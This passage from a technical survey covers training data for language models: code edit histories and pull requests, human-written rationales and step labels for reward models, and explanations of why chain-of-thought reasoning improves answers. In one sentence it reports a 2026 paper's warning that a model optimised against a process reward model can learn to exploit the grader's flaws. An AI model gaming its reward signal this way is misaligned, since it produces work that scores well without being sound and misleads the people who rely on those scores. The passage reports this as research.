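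Google deployed several tools based on DIDACT. One proposes edits in response to code reviewers' comments. Frömmgen and Kharatyan (2023), in *Resolving code review comments with ML*, reported that it made a suggestion for about half of the relevant comments. Programmers looked at about 40% of the suggestions and applied 40% to 50% of those, so about 8% to 10% of relevant comments led to an applied suggestion. Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, reported that over 8% of comments were resolved with AI help. Another tool adapts pasted code to its new surroundings. In a Google Research study, about 40,000 engineers accepted 42.5% of the tool's suggestions.

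A third tool repairs failed builds. In *Safely repairing broken builds with ML*, Johnston and Tang (2024) gave it to a random half of Google's programmers for 11 weeks. Those programmers submitted about 2% more changes per week and spent about 2% less time coding each one, with no detectable increase in faults. The experiment shows that the tool was useful, but not that training on the development process made it useful, because the other half of the programmers had no such tool.

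Google later added this kind of data to its main family of models. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) describes Gemini for Google, a version of Gemini trained further on roughly a trillion tokens of company data. The data includes timelines of the tools programmers used, the searches they made and the documentation they opened, which commits don't record. In a blind test with 29,000 developers, the specialised model needed 23% fewer iterations than ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro to do what a developer asked. Code that developers accepted from it was also about 17% more likely to survive into the final submission.

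However, ordinary Gemini had never seen Google's private code. Developers given the model complained that it struggled with the company's own build rules and imports, which a model could learn from finished files. Kini and colleagues also tried to add more process data by reconstructing plausible steps from finished changes, but this data set made the model worse at calling tools.

### How daVinci-Dev turns a pull request into a training sample

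Zeng and colleagues worked with public records. They mid-trained two sizes of Qwen2.5, an openly available model, mostly on pull requests, which they converted as follows:

1. They downloaded merged pull requests from GitHub, leaving out those that bots had created. For the Python part of the data, they kept only changes to between one and five Python files, which left 6 million pull requests out of 13 million.
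2. They worked out from the finished change which files it altered, and retrieved the full text of those files from before the first commit.
3. They had another language model summarise the pull request and rewrite uninformative commit messages such as "fix".
4. They arranged everything in one document: a description of the project, the issue if there was one, the pull request's own description, the full files, the summary, and then each commit message followed by its edits. In the Python part, an edit consists of a passage to find and a passage to put in its place, which is how many coding agents make changes.
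5. They discarded samples longer than 32,000 tokens and all projects that appear in the benchmark they planned to use.

The layout imitates an agent that finds the relevant files, reads them and then edits them. But Zeng and colleagues identified the relevant files from the finished change, so the samples never show anyone opening the wrong file. The waitress sample goes straight to `task.py`, whatever the programmer looked at first. The text before each edit gives the model a good selection of information for making that edit, but doesn't record how anyone gathered it.

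The pull requests came to 68.6 billion tokens, with 41.9 billion in the Python part and 26.7 billion in a general part from the 10,000 most popular projects in any language. Because these samples contain no test results, Zeng and colleagues added 3.1 billion tokens from real runs, in which an existing model, GLM-4.6, attempted programming tasks with working tools and tests. They kept about 18,500 successful runs and 55,500 failed ones.

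They then fine-tuned their models on the successful runs and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported problems from real Python projects. A model solves a problem if its change passes that problem's tests.

| Mid-training data | 32-billion-parameter model | 72-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 56.6% |
| Python pull requests | 52.9% | 56.5% |
| All pull requests | 54.1% | 58.2% |
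| Python pull requests and real runs | 53.6% | 57.8% |
| All pull requests and real runs | 56.1% | 58.5% |

Training on nearly 42 billion tokens of Python pull requests alone made no difference, although every problem in the benchmark is in Python. Adding the general part raised the scores by 1.2 and 1.7 points. This is odd if the benefit comes from data that closely resembles the test, though differences this small may not mean much.

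Pull requests helped more when the fine-tuning was weaker. When the larger model was fine-tuned on a smaller, public set of runs, mid-training on all the pull requests raised its score from 38.0% to 46.4%. Without any fine-tuning, it scored 47.1% after mid-training on real runs alone and 54.8% after mid-training on both runs and Python pull requests. So models seem to learn something useful from pull requests that they can also learn from a large supply of successful runs. But pull requests do not replace runs entirely. Zeng and colleagues report that their models could work as agents straight after mid-training only if the data included runs.

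The benchmark behind these percentages has flaws. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed to solve. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), at least 59.4% of them, or 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions, and leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Zeng and colleagues had repaired a few faulty tests themselves, so their scores are not strictly comparable with those of other teams. The rows of the table are easier to compare, since the models started from the same Qwen versions and were scored on the same test, but a difference of one point is only five problems.

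### The October 2026 recipe

*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger recipe from the chip company NVIDIA. Pull requests and their linked issues make up 41% of the training tokens, and whole repositories (all of a project's files together) make up 20%. Another 3% comes from diffs and file histories, and about 1% from build and system logs. Repeated pretraining text accounts for 20% and other long documents for 5%.

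The remaining 10% is agent traces, which are records of models working with tools. Singhal and colleagues included them because the natural records lack examples of an agent using tools over many steps, testing its changes or recovering from failures. For example, a pull request may contain the corrected code but not the error message that led to the correction.

To measure how much the traces contributed, Singhal and colleagues trained two versions of a 30-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens each, one with the traces and one without, and gave both the same fine-tuning. On SWE-bench Verified, a model with no mid-training scored 59.7%, the version without traces 60.5%, and the version with traces 63.5%. The natural records added less than a point, and the traces added another three. Each comparison relied on a single training run, and the researchers warn that differences of one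 or two points may be noise.

The contrast was larger across six different harnesses, the programs that pass a model's commands to a computer and return the results. The average score was 48.1% without mid-training, 49.9% with natural records only and 59.8% with traces as well. The traces came from more than ten harnesses, so some of this gain may reflect familiarity with different command formats.

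Singhal and colleagues still kept traces to a small share of the blend. They argue that training mostly on traces would amount to a very long round of fine-tuning, which can reduce what a model later gains from reinforcement learning. When they extended the full blend to 500 billion tokens, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 60.7% to 64.5%, and the score on a version with other programming languages rose from 55.8% to 62.8%. A 120-billion-parameter model improved from 11.7% to 15.7% on a hard benchmark of long tasks, but did not improve on the version with other programming languages.

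### Squashed, tidied and rewritten histories

Suppose a programmer makes four commits: a test that exposes a bug, a fix that breaks something else, a commit that removes this fix, and a fix that works. Many projects squash a pull request when they merge it, which combines its commits into one. The project's main history then contains the test and the working fix, but not the failed one. GitHub's page for the pull request still lists all four commits, so Zeng and colleagues' method would recover them. A developer who downloaded only the main history would not see the failed fix. If the programmer squashed the commits before uploading them, it would be missing from the pull request page too.

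Google's snapshots would preserve the failed fix, but a model's training data may not include it. To train the build-repair tool, Johnston and Tang collected every snapshot from when a build broke until it worked again. Each training example then paired the broken code and its error messages with the overall difference between the first snapshot and the last, which leaves out anything the programmer tried and then undid. This is sensible for a tool that suggests fixes, because users don't want it to suggest the failed attempt first.

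Programmers can also tidy a history before releasing it. Git lets them reorder commits, merge small corrections into earlier ones and rewrite the messages. The programmer in the example might publish two commits, first the test and then the fix, as if she had got it right immediately. The result is a finished document in the form of a history. It resembles Reichenbach's rational reconstruction, except that he would have kept her mistakes. A learner might prefer it to the original, because writing a test before attempting a fix is a sound method whether or not this programmer followed it. But the tidied history does not show how to notice that a fix has failed and abandon it.

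Commit messages written by a model raise a different problem, because the model has already seen the edit when it writes them. Zeng and colleagues gave a model each original message, a summary of the pull request and the diff, and asked it to improve the message's "clarity and educational value". For a change to the waitress project, the model wrote "Remove the strip() call from header value processing in get_environment()". This describes the change accurately but leaves out the reason for it, which is in the issue. Zeng and colleagues nonetheless present such messages as a stand-in for the reasoning before an edit.

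The rewritten messages may still be good training data. The word "fix" gives a model little to predict forty changed lines from, but a clear description lets it learn to carry out instructions. It learns less about deciding what to do, because the description already contains the decision. As more programmers let models write their code and commit messages, the original histories will increasingly have the same weakness. According to a figure cited by Kini and colleagues, AI writes or drafts over 75% of Google's code.

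### Whether order helps, or only relevant data

A model that improves after training on edit histories may have learned from the order of the changes, or simply from more code, more descriptions of bugs, or longer documents. To separate these explanations, researchers could train one model on pull requests with their commits in order and another on the same pull requests with only the overall change. Neither Zeng and colleagues nor Singhal and colleagues report this experiment.

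Zeng and colleagues argue that keeping files and edits together works better than splitting them into separate exercises, as the earlier Kimi-Dev recipe did. With the same fine-tuning data, their larger model scored 46.4% after 68.6 billion tokens of mid-training, while Kimi-Dev scored about 46% after roughly 150 billion. This suggests that their data was more efficient. But the two recipes differ in much more than layout, and a sample can keep files and edits together even if it contains only one commit.

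Reid and Neubig tested the value of history more directly by varying how many previous edits EditPro was given. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to what the editors did next. On Wikipedia, perplexity was 57.3 when the model had only the current version, 53.9 when it also had the previous edit, and 50.8 when it had the previous two. On code, the figures were 34.2, 30.9 and 29.5. Earlier edits therefore contain information about the next edit that the current text lacks, as in Maniatis and Tarlow's example of the deleted input.

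Some of that information is of limited use for learning to write. Wikipedia editors often undo vandalism, and a model that can see the vandal's edit can predict fairly well what the next editor will restore. In such cases, giving the model one more previous edit reduced its perplexity on the new text from 123.9 to 67.8. The model also learned to reproduce vandalism along with normal editing. When Reid and Neubig had it generate a series of edits to a sentence about Europe, it replaced most of the sentence with gibberish and then partly restored it.

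Singhal and colleagues ran a second test using file histories, each containing a file's first version, the commits that changed it in order, and its final version. They trained two models on 10 billion tokens, one of them with diffs and histories as half of its data, then asked both to read a file's full history and write out the final version. The model trained on histories had learned to follow a sequence of changes and reproduced 29.8% of the files exactly, compared with 1.3% for the other.

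But programming involves more than following changes someone else has made. Singhal and colleagues found that scores on this test did not reliably predict how well a model would do as an agent after fine-tuning. They did not measure how much the histories alone contributed to SWE-bench performance. The histories also had a median of only three commits, so a model could learn little from their order.

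## Human-written rationales and worked solutions as training data

Commit messages often leave out why a programmer made a change. Some researchers have directly collected rationales, which are human-written explanations or worked solutions attached to an answer. A rationale might show the steps from a word problem to its numerical answer, or explain why one sentence contradicts another.

People who write rationales usually know the answer before they start, although the result can look like a record of how they reached it. Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, gave online workers a multiple-choice question with its correct answer and asked why that answer was the most appropriate. Somebody thinking aloud, by contrast, is still looking for the answer and may mention ideas that lead nowhere. Ericsson and Simon would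 have put a rationale at their third level of report, where people explain instead of voicing their thoughts. A rationale may not report the writer's thinking at all, since a worker can explain why an answer is right without having found it.

A rationale is therefore finished text, written for a reader. *MathEDU* (2025) is a project on training a model to tutor students in mathematics. The model receives a problem, a rationale from an existing collection and a student's attempt, and has to find the wrong equations in the attempt. The attempt is closer to a process record, because it can include mistakes that the student never noticed.

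### Early collections

For *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017), Ling, Yogatama and colleagues assembled about 100,000 algebra problems with rationales. They took 34,202 from material for exams such as the GMAT, a business school admission test, and hired online workers to write 70,318 more. Each worker saw five problems, chose one, and wrote a similar problem with its own rationale. Some invented new problems, while others only changed the numbers. A few broke the rules by copying from the web. Ling and colleagues could detect this because several workers would submit the same problem.

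One of the rationales answers a question about which of five functions satisfies an equation. The writer tests the first option, finds that it fails, and moves on to the second. Testing the options in turn is a sensible way to answer this question, so the rejected option is part of the method and not a mistake that the writer repaired, even though the rationale resembles a record of a search.

Ling and colleagues built a model that inferred a hidden program of arithmetic operations behind each rationale. The intermediate numbers in the rationale let the model search for a few operations at a time instead of the whole program. It answered 36.4% of the test questions correctly, mostly ones that needed only one or two operations. Ordinary neural networks trained on the same rationales scored about 20%, no better than guessing among five options. Rationales alone were therefore not enough for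 models of that period, though Ling and colleagues report that their model could not learn the task without them.

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) collected reasons for labels instead of solutions to problems. It used an existing set of 570,000 sentence pairs, each labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Workers saw the correct label, highlighted the words that justified it, and wrote an explanation using at least half of those words. In one pair, the first sentence describes an adult holding a stick and the second describes an adult walking away empty-handed. A worker explained that these contradict each other because holding a stick involves using one's hands.

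The explanations did not improve the model's accuracy at choosing labels, which was 83.96% with them and 84.01% without. In a sample of 100 pairs, only about 35% of the explanations it wrote were correct when it chose the right label. A version that wrote its explanation before choosing the label gave correct explanations 64% of the time, but its label accuracy fell to 81.7%.

Rajani and colleagues had more success with CoS-E, a set of about 8,600 explanations for common-sense questions. Adding the human explanations during training raised a model's accuracy from 63.8% to 65.5%. They also trained a second model on the human explanations and had it explain every question, including the test questions. With these explanations, the first model's accuracy rose to 72.6%. Only the second model's explanations were available during the test, so the results don't show that they were better than people's.

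When the model could also read human explanations during the test, it scored about 90%. But the people who wrote them knew the answers, and an explanation written that way can give the answer away without showing how to reach it. Of these explanations, 58% contained the answer. Camburu and colleagues likewise found that a network could recover the correct label from the explanation alone 97% of the time.

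### GSM8K

OpenAI's GSM8K contains 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve. For *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues hired contractors to write the problems and solutions and told them to explain their work as much as possible. Contractors could start from questions generated by the language model GPT-3. Other workers then solved every problem again, and the researchers repaired or discarded any problem where the answers differed. In a further check of a smaller sample, the answers still differed on 1.7% of problems. These checks compared only final answers, so they would not have detected a solution that skipped a step.

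In one problem, Jeff and Brad divide $100 so that Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. The question is how much Jeff gets. The solution has two lines:

> Brad gets 100/5 = 20 dollars.
>
> Jeff gets 20 × 4 = 80 dollars.

As in the limit proof, the reader meets a 5 with no explanation. Someone solving the problem for the first time might take these steps:

| Step | In the written solution? |
|---|---|
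| Notice that both amounts are unknown, so dividing 100 by 4 won't work | No |
| Treat Brad's money as one share and Jeff's as four | No |
| Add the shares to get five | No |
| Divide 100 by 5 | Yes |
| Multiply 20 by 4 | Yes |
| Check that 80 and 20 add up to 100 | No |

The contractor may not have taken any of the missing steps, because someone who makes up a problem can choose 80 and 20 first and write the question around them. In that case, nobody solved the problem until another worker checked the answer.

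The solutions were still useful. A 6-billion-parameter model trained on them solved 20.6% of the test problems, compared with 5.2% when it was trained to give only the answer. But a 175-billion-parameter model got the Jeff and Brad problem wrong. It supplied the missing algebra and reached $5x = 100$, then wrote that $x$ was 25 and that Jeff got $100. The final check in the table would have shown that this left nothing for Brad.

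Cobbe and colleagues estimated, by what they called a naive extrapolation, that a model would need $10^{16}$ parameters to solve 80% of the problems through this kind of training alone. They got better results by having a model generate 100 solutions to each problem and training a second model, the verifier, to choose among them. They trained the verifier on whether each solution reached the right final answer. With a verifier, the 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed the 175-billion-parameter model without one.

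### Minerva and mathematics on the web

Developers can also use solutions and explanations that people have already written for one another. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) produced a model called Minerva by training Google's PaLM further on a 38.5-billion-token collection of web pages and research papers containing mathematics. They took care to preserve formulas, which many methods of extracting text from web pages damage or remove.

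On MATH, a set of competition problems, the largest model's score rose from 8.8% to 33.6%. When it attempted each problem 64 times and gave its most common answer, it scored 50.3%. On the easier GSM8K problems, its score for a single attempt rose only from 56.5% to 58.8%.

The result for MATH is strong evidence that finished text can teach a workable method. However, web pages about mathematics range from terse proofs to detailed tutorials, and Lewkowycz and colleagues did not test which kind helped. They also graded only the final answers, so the scores do not show how often Minerva's steps were sound.

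### Labelling the steps of a solution

In process supervision, people no longer write the solution. A model writes it, and they judge each step. A second model learns from these judgements to score the steps of new solutions, and is called a process reward model (PRM). An outcome reward model (ORM) instead learns to predict whether the final answer is correct. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines them as

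$$p = \text{ORM}(q, x), \qquad p_t = \text{PRM}([q, x_{1:t-1}], x_t)$$

where $q$ is the problem, $x$ is the whole solution and $x_t$ is its step number $t$. The ORM gives one probability for the solution, and the PRM gives one for each step.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared training on the human solutions in GSM8K with a method that rewarded correct final answers. The two methods gave wrong answers at similar rates, 22.3% and 23.5%. But among solutions with the right answer, 11.4% contained a faulty step after training on human solutions, and 19.8% did after rewarding answers. The figures for faulty steps are less certain, because the raters often disagreed about whether a step was faulty.

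Uesato and colleagues also had people mark the first major mistake in each of 1,560 machine-written solutions, and trained a process-supervised reward model (PRM) on the results. It was only slightly better at choosing among solutions than an outcome-supervised reward model (ORM). The ORM's scores matched people's judgements of the steps more closely than they matched the final-answer labels it was trained on. On simple arithmetic, training a model to judge final answers may also teach it to recognise good steps, though Uesato and colleagues caution that this may be specific to GSM8K.

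In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison on the harder MATH problems, with far more human labels. Their data set, PRM800K, contains 800,000 judgements of individual steps. Labellers stopped at the first mistake in each solution. To score a complete solution, the researchers multiplied the probabilities that the PRM gave to its steps. For example, a solution with three steps given 0.99, 0.98 and 0.40 would score 0.39.

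Lightman and colleagues had a model write 1,860 solutions to each MATH problem and used each method to choose one. They also tested the methods on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, which the models could not have seen in pretraining, with 100 solutions per question.

| How the answer was chosen | MATH problems solved | Exam questions solved |
|---|---|---|
| PRM, trained on step labels | 78.2% | 72.9% |
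| ORM, trained on final answers | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Most common answer | 69.6% | 61.3% |

The PRM and ORM were trained on different solutions, so the table alone does not isolate the effect of the labels. The ORM had about ten times as much training data, whereas the PRM's data included many wrong solutions chosen because they looked convincing. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed. Step labels gave better results with every amount of data tested. Human labels would have cost too much, so the experiment used labels from the large PRM, and its result depends on those being a good substitute for human labels.

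"Let's Verify Step by Step" attributes the advantage of step labels over whole-solution labels to the information each provides. Most machine-written solutions to a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so marking one as wrong tells the learner little. Marking the first bad step locates the error and shows that the earlier steps were sound. The paper suggests that Uesato and colleagues found a smaller difference because they had collected fewer step labels.

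### Cost, shortcuts and missing repairs

Annotators must understand a problem to judge the steps of its solution, and even then some of their judgements are unusable. Uesato and colleagues discarded about a fifth of their annotations because the annotators disagreed too often or the problems were ambiguous. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes human labelling of steps as costly, slow and hard to scale, especially in fields that need experts.

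Writers of explanations also take shortcuts. Camburu and colleagues found that 11% of their explanations followed a template, such as "Just because" followed by the first sentence and "doesn't mean" followed by the second. They had these explanations rewritten, but in a sample of 1,000 they still judged almost 10% of the content wrong or missing. Workers had an incentive to be brief and often gave only one of the reasons required. *NILE* (2020), a later project that used the data, dropped every explanation that contained one of the two sentences in full. Such filters can remove copied text, but they don't show whether the writer of a plausible explanation had thought about it.

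The solutions also rarely show anyone noticing and fixing an error, and step labels do not make up for this. Under Uesato and colleagues' rules, a step is a major mistake if the solver would have to undo it to reach the right answer, and every later step then counts as incorrect too. If a model writes that Jeff gets $100, notes that Brad would get nothing, and corrects itself, the correction would get the same label as the mistake. Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling before any correction, and their formula gives a low score to any solution with one bad step. These rules work for choosing a clean solution to show a student, but they do not reward a model for learning to recover from mistakes.

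### What people contribute now

By 2025, researchers could produce step labels without people. In a common method that *MM-PRM* describes, a model completes a partial solution many times. If six of eight attempts reach the right answer, the latest step scores 0.75. The score depends on how the model continues, so a wrong step can score well if the model usually corrects it later. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) instead takes labels from a teacher model's internal confidence, measured by how that model distributes work among its component networks.

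Automatic labels have their own problems. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) still describes human labels as reliable but expensive, and notes that locating the first error remains difficult for models. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), existing PRMs typically fail to generalise to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained to get high scores from a PRM can learn to exploit the PRM's flaws instead of reasoning better.

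Models can now learn more from reasoning they generate themselves than from human solutions, at least in mathematics, but they may still need people to supply problems and answers. Uesato and colleagues' answer-rewarding method already worked this way in 2022, using thousands of human-written problems with answers but only five human-written example solutions. *TinyGSM* (2023) had GPT-3.5 write both the problems and the solutions for training a small model. The researchers trained a verifier on GSM8K's roughly 7,000 human-written training problems. The model and verifier, with 1.3 billion parameters each, together reached 81.5% on GSM8K, passing the 80% that Cobbe and colleagues had thought was far off. GPT-3.5 had learned from human writing, though, so human solutions may have contributed indirectly.

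Human solutions could also provide hints during reinforcement learning. If a model fails every attempt at a problem, all its attempts get the same score, so training can't favor the better ones. Given the first two lines of a human solution, the model might occasionally succeed, and training could then reinforce those successes. The developer would have to remove the hints eventually, because the model also needs to learn how to begin a solution.

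Written standards are useful even when a model does the writing. *ODSA* (2026) includes instructions for turning a model's derivation into a short list of steps that a reader can check. They tell the model to "State the logic, not the search" and to leave out abandoned routes unless the argument depends on ruling them out. This guidance is for a model, whereas Cobbe and colleagues gave theirs to human contractors. A model trained on these solutions would again see few of the failed attempts behind them.

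Researchers also need people's judgements to test automatic graders. *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces* (Nandi, Saxena and Chakraborty, 2026) compares several measures of reasoning quality with human ratings on four sets of problems. It uses a correlation that is 0 when a measure and the raters' scores are unrelated and 1 when they rank everything the same way. A language model acting as judge scored between 0.00 and 0.07. The paper's own method scored 0.17 to 0.34, but would still often disagree with a human rater about which of two pieces of reasoning was better.

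## Why writing out intermediate steps improves a model's answers

GPT-4 failed ten times to multiply 3523 by 5573 for Newman, giving its answers without any working. Somebody using the school method would write one partial product for each digit of 5573 and then add the products.

| Line | Result | Work the line requires |
|---|---|---|
| 3523 × 3 | 10,569 | Four products of single digits, with carries |
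| 3523 × 70 | 246,610 | Four more, and a zero |
| 3523 × 500 | 1,761,500 | Four more, and two zeros |
| 3523 × 5,000 | 17,615,000 | Four more, and three zeros |
| Sum | 19,633,679 | Addition only |

A model that gives the answer first must start with the leading digits, which depend on almost everything else. The three largest partial products add up to 19,623,110. Adding the smallest changes the fourth digit from 2 to 3, so a model that writes 1963 without guessing must already have taken all four into account. To do so, it has to work out sixteen products of single digits and carry from right to left, even though it writes from left to right.

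Each written line reduces this load. For 3523 × 3, the model needs only four of the sixteen products. Once 10,569 is on the page, the model can read it instead of working it out again, and by the last line it has no multiplication left to do. Writing the running totals 257,179 and 2,018,679 could make the addition easier too. A weak model might still struggle with 3523 × 3, because the 1 at the front of 10,569 comes from a carry, but it could write 9,000 + 1,500 + 60 + 9 first.

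### The first experiments

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) called the space where a model writes its intermediate steps a scratchpad. They pointed out that a model has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot spend more computation on a harder problem before it starts to answer. They therefore had the model write out the steps before answering. To teach a model to add 29 and 57, they gave it a target text showing that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 carried, that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and that the answer is 86.

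"Show Your Work: Scratchpads for Intermediate Computation with Language Models" fine-tuned models with between 2 million and 1 billion parameters on 100,000 additions of numbers with up to eight digits. Above a certain size, models that wrote out intermediate steps in a scratchpad could do these additions, and larger models also did better on numbers with nine or ten digits. Models that answered directly failed at every size tested.

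Nye and colleagues also had a 137-billion-parameter model predict the output of Python programs. The model's scratchpad was a trace, which repeats each line of the program as it runs, followed by the value of every variable.

| Task | Direct answer | Scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomials, with four examples in the prompt | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| Polynomials, after fine-tuning a smaller model | 31.8% | 50.7% |
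| Artificial Python programs, after fine-tuning | 20% | 41.5% |
| Human-written programs, after training on 374 problems | 10.3% | 5.1% |
| Human-written programs, after training on 17,000 more programs | 5.1% | 17.3% |

The fourth row shows that a scratchpad can make things worse when a model has seen few examples of how to use one.

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) used prompting instead of training to get models to write a chain of thought, meaning intermediate steps before the answer. Their prompt contained eight problems with worked solutions, followed by the problem they wanted solved. On the GSM8K word problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's largest PaLM model from 17.9% to 56.9%. GPT-3, about a third of PaLM's size, had reached 55% with fine-tuning and a verifier. Most models with fewer than 10 billion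 parameters did worse with a chain of thought, because their steps were fluent but illogical.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the worked examples as well. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write out its reasoning, then used a second prompt to extract its answer. With an OpenAI model of the time, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of easier multi-step problems.

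### Serial computation

Researchers have offered several explanations for these gains, and the one Nye and colleagues suggested has the most mathematical support. Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Within one pass, results can move only from lower layers to higher ones, so the number of layers limits how many dependent operations the model can perform in sequence. Each token the model writes goes back in at the bottom layer, so a model that writes 10,569 can start its next calculation from that number with the whole stack available again. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as an increase in effective depth proportional to the number of tokens written.

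They used complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, to identify which problems need the extra depth. The class TC⁰ contains problems that can be solved by circuits of fixed depth whose gates can count how many of their inputs are on. In NC¹, the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. In both classes, the number of gates may grow no faster than a fixed power of that length. Most researchers believe NC¹ is larger, but nobody has proved it.

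Feng and colleagues studied how transformers evaluate long arithmetic expressions with brackets. To avoid large numbers, they used arithmetic modulo a prime, which keeps only remainders, so 5 × 4 is 6 modulo 7. If the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, some expressions are too long for a transformer with a fixed number of layers to evaluate directly, unless its width grows faster than any fixed power of the expression's length. If the transformer writes out each simplification, five layers and a fixed width are enough.

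Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, asked how the number of steps matters. They write $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ for the problems that some transformer can solve when it writes $t(n)$ tokens before answering an input of length $n$, and prove that

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n)$$

The left side covers every problem that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about $t(n)$ steps. A transformer can imitate the machine by writing one token per machine step. The right side covers every problem the machine can solve with about $t(n) + \log n$ cells of memory. Adding a separate limit on running time gives the following picture, assuming, as is widely believed, that several complexity classes differ.

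| Tokens written for an input of length n | Problems a transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | TC⁰ at most | Cannot simulate every finite-state machine |
| About log n | L at most, the problems that need only about log n memory | Still cannot always tell whether one-way streets connect two places |
| About n | All regular languages, and perhaps more | Can simulate any finite-state machine |
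| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly P, the problems solvable in that kind of time | Can solve systems of linear equations |

A finite-state machine reads symbols one at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. The regular languages are the sets of strings that such machines can recognise. A finite-state machine can keep track of a ball under five cups. Its state is the cup with the ball under it, and each rearrangement of the cups may change the state. Kojima and colleagues tried a similar task with three shuffled objects, and accuracy rose from 31.3% to 52.4% when the model wrote out intermediate steps. The puzzle is too small to test theorems about ever longer inputs, but the gain is in the direction they suggest.

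The left-hand result depends on an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer reads earlier tokens, and on a slight change to how the network rescales its numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal note that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps would probably be impractical. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Li and colleagues assume less precise arithmetic. Under that assumption, a transformer that answers at once is limited to AC⁰, a class of problems that excludes even checking whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s. With $T$ written steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit with $T$ gates can solve. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, essentially all known results still place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰, while an unlimited chain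 lets them simulate any Turing machine.

Multiplying two whole numbers of any length is in TC⁰, because all the digit products can be computed in parallel and then added. These theorems therefore do not rule out a transformer that answers 3523 × 5573 immediately, so GPT-4's failure must have some other cause.

### Locality

Prystawski, Li and Goodman propose that written steps can connect facts from separate documents. They start from the observation that documents in training text tend to mention related things near each other. Many documents give the year of Mozart's death, 1791, and many date the start of the French Revolution to 1789, but few say whether Mozart was alive when it started. A model can answer that question by writing down both dates and comparing them.

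Multiplication fits this account too. Tables of single-digit products are common on the web, while most products of two four-digit numbers probably appear nowhere. Each line of the school method breaks a problem missing from the training text into a few smaller ones that are common there.

The serial computation and locality explanations predict different results. If steps help by adding computation, they should help most with long chains of dependent operations, whatever the training text contains. If they help by joining facts, they should help with the Mozart question, even though comparing two dates takes little computation. They should also stop helping once the conclusion appears directly in the training text. The cleanest comparison would therefore keep the questions the same and change which facts appear together in training.

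Models may need training in how to combine facts. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to apply a series of operations to strings of text. When they left one operation out of the reinforcement learning stage, examples of that operation on its own did not make up for the gap, and the model had to be trained on it in combination with others. A model could thus have learned both of Mozart's dates and still be bad at using one fact to find the next.

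### Imitation of worked text

Training data also includes many worked solutions. On this account, "Let's think step by step" makes the text resemble a tutorial or a model answer, and the model continues it as one. The wording should then affect accuracy even when it adds no information about the problem. Kojima and colleagues found that it did when they compared 16 phrases on MultiArith. "Let's think step by step" gave the highest accuracy, 78.7%, while "Let's think" gave 57.5%. "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8% and "It's a beautiful day" 13.1%, compared with 17.7% for no phrase.

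None of these phrases teaches arithmetic, so the model must already have been able to write the steps. It may have learned this from worked solutions in its pretraining text or from later fine-tuning. Kojima and colleagues could not determine which, because the developers had not published details of the training data.

Imitation may explain where the steps come from, but not why the answer after them is better. The steps have to come before the answer to help. When Wei and colleagues prompted models to give the answer first and the reasoning afterwards, accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning. This is evidence against one possible explanation, that documents with careful working usually have correct answers, so a model imitating them becomes more accurate throughout. If that were the reason, reasoning placed after the answer should have helped too.

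A model can also imitate worked solutions too closely. Kong and colleagues note that a model fine-tuned on demonstrations alone often learns a small stock of standard solutions and falters when it has to combine familiar steps in an unfamiliar way. They argue that a single demonstration per problem does not show which parts belong to the method and which to the example. A pupil who had only seen 3523 × 5573 worked out might conclude that multiplication always takes four lines of working.

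### Extra training, or extra tokens

Scratchpad training gives a model more room to work when it answers, and also more to learn from, because the training examples include every carry and not just the final sum. To separate these effects, Nye and colleagues took models trained to add with a scratchpad and trained them further to answer directly. The scratchpad training did not significantly improve the direct answers. For addition, most of the gain therefore seems to come from writing out the steps when answering.

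Wei and colleagues concluded that the extra computation from writing more tokens does not by itself explain the success of chain of thought. They prompted models to write a row of dots before the answer, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. Accuracy was about the same as when the models answered directly.

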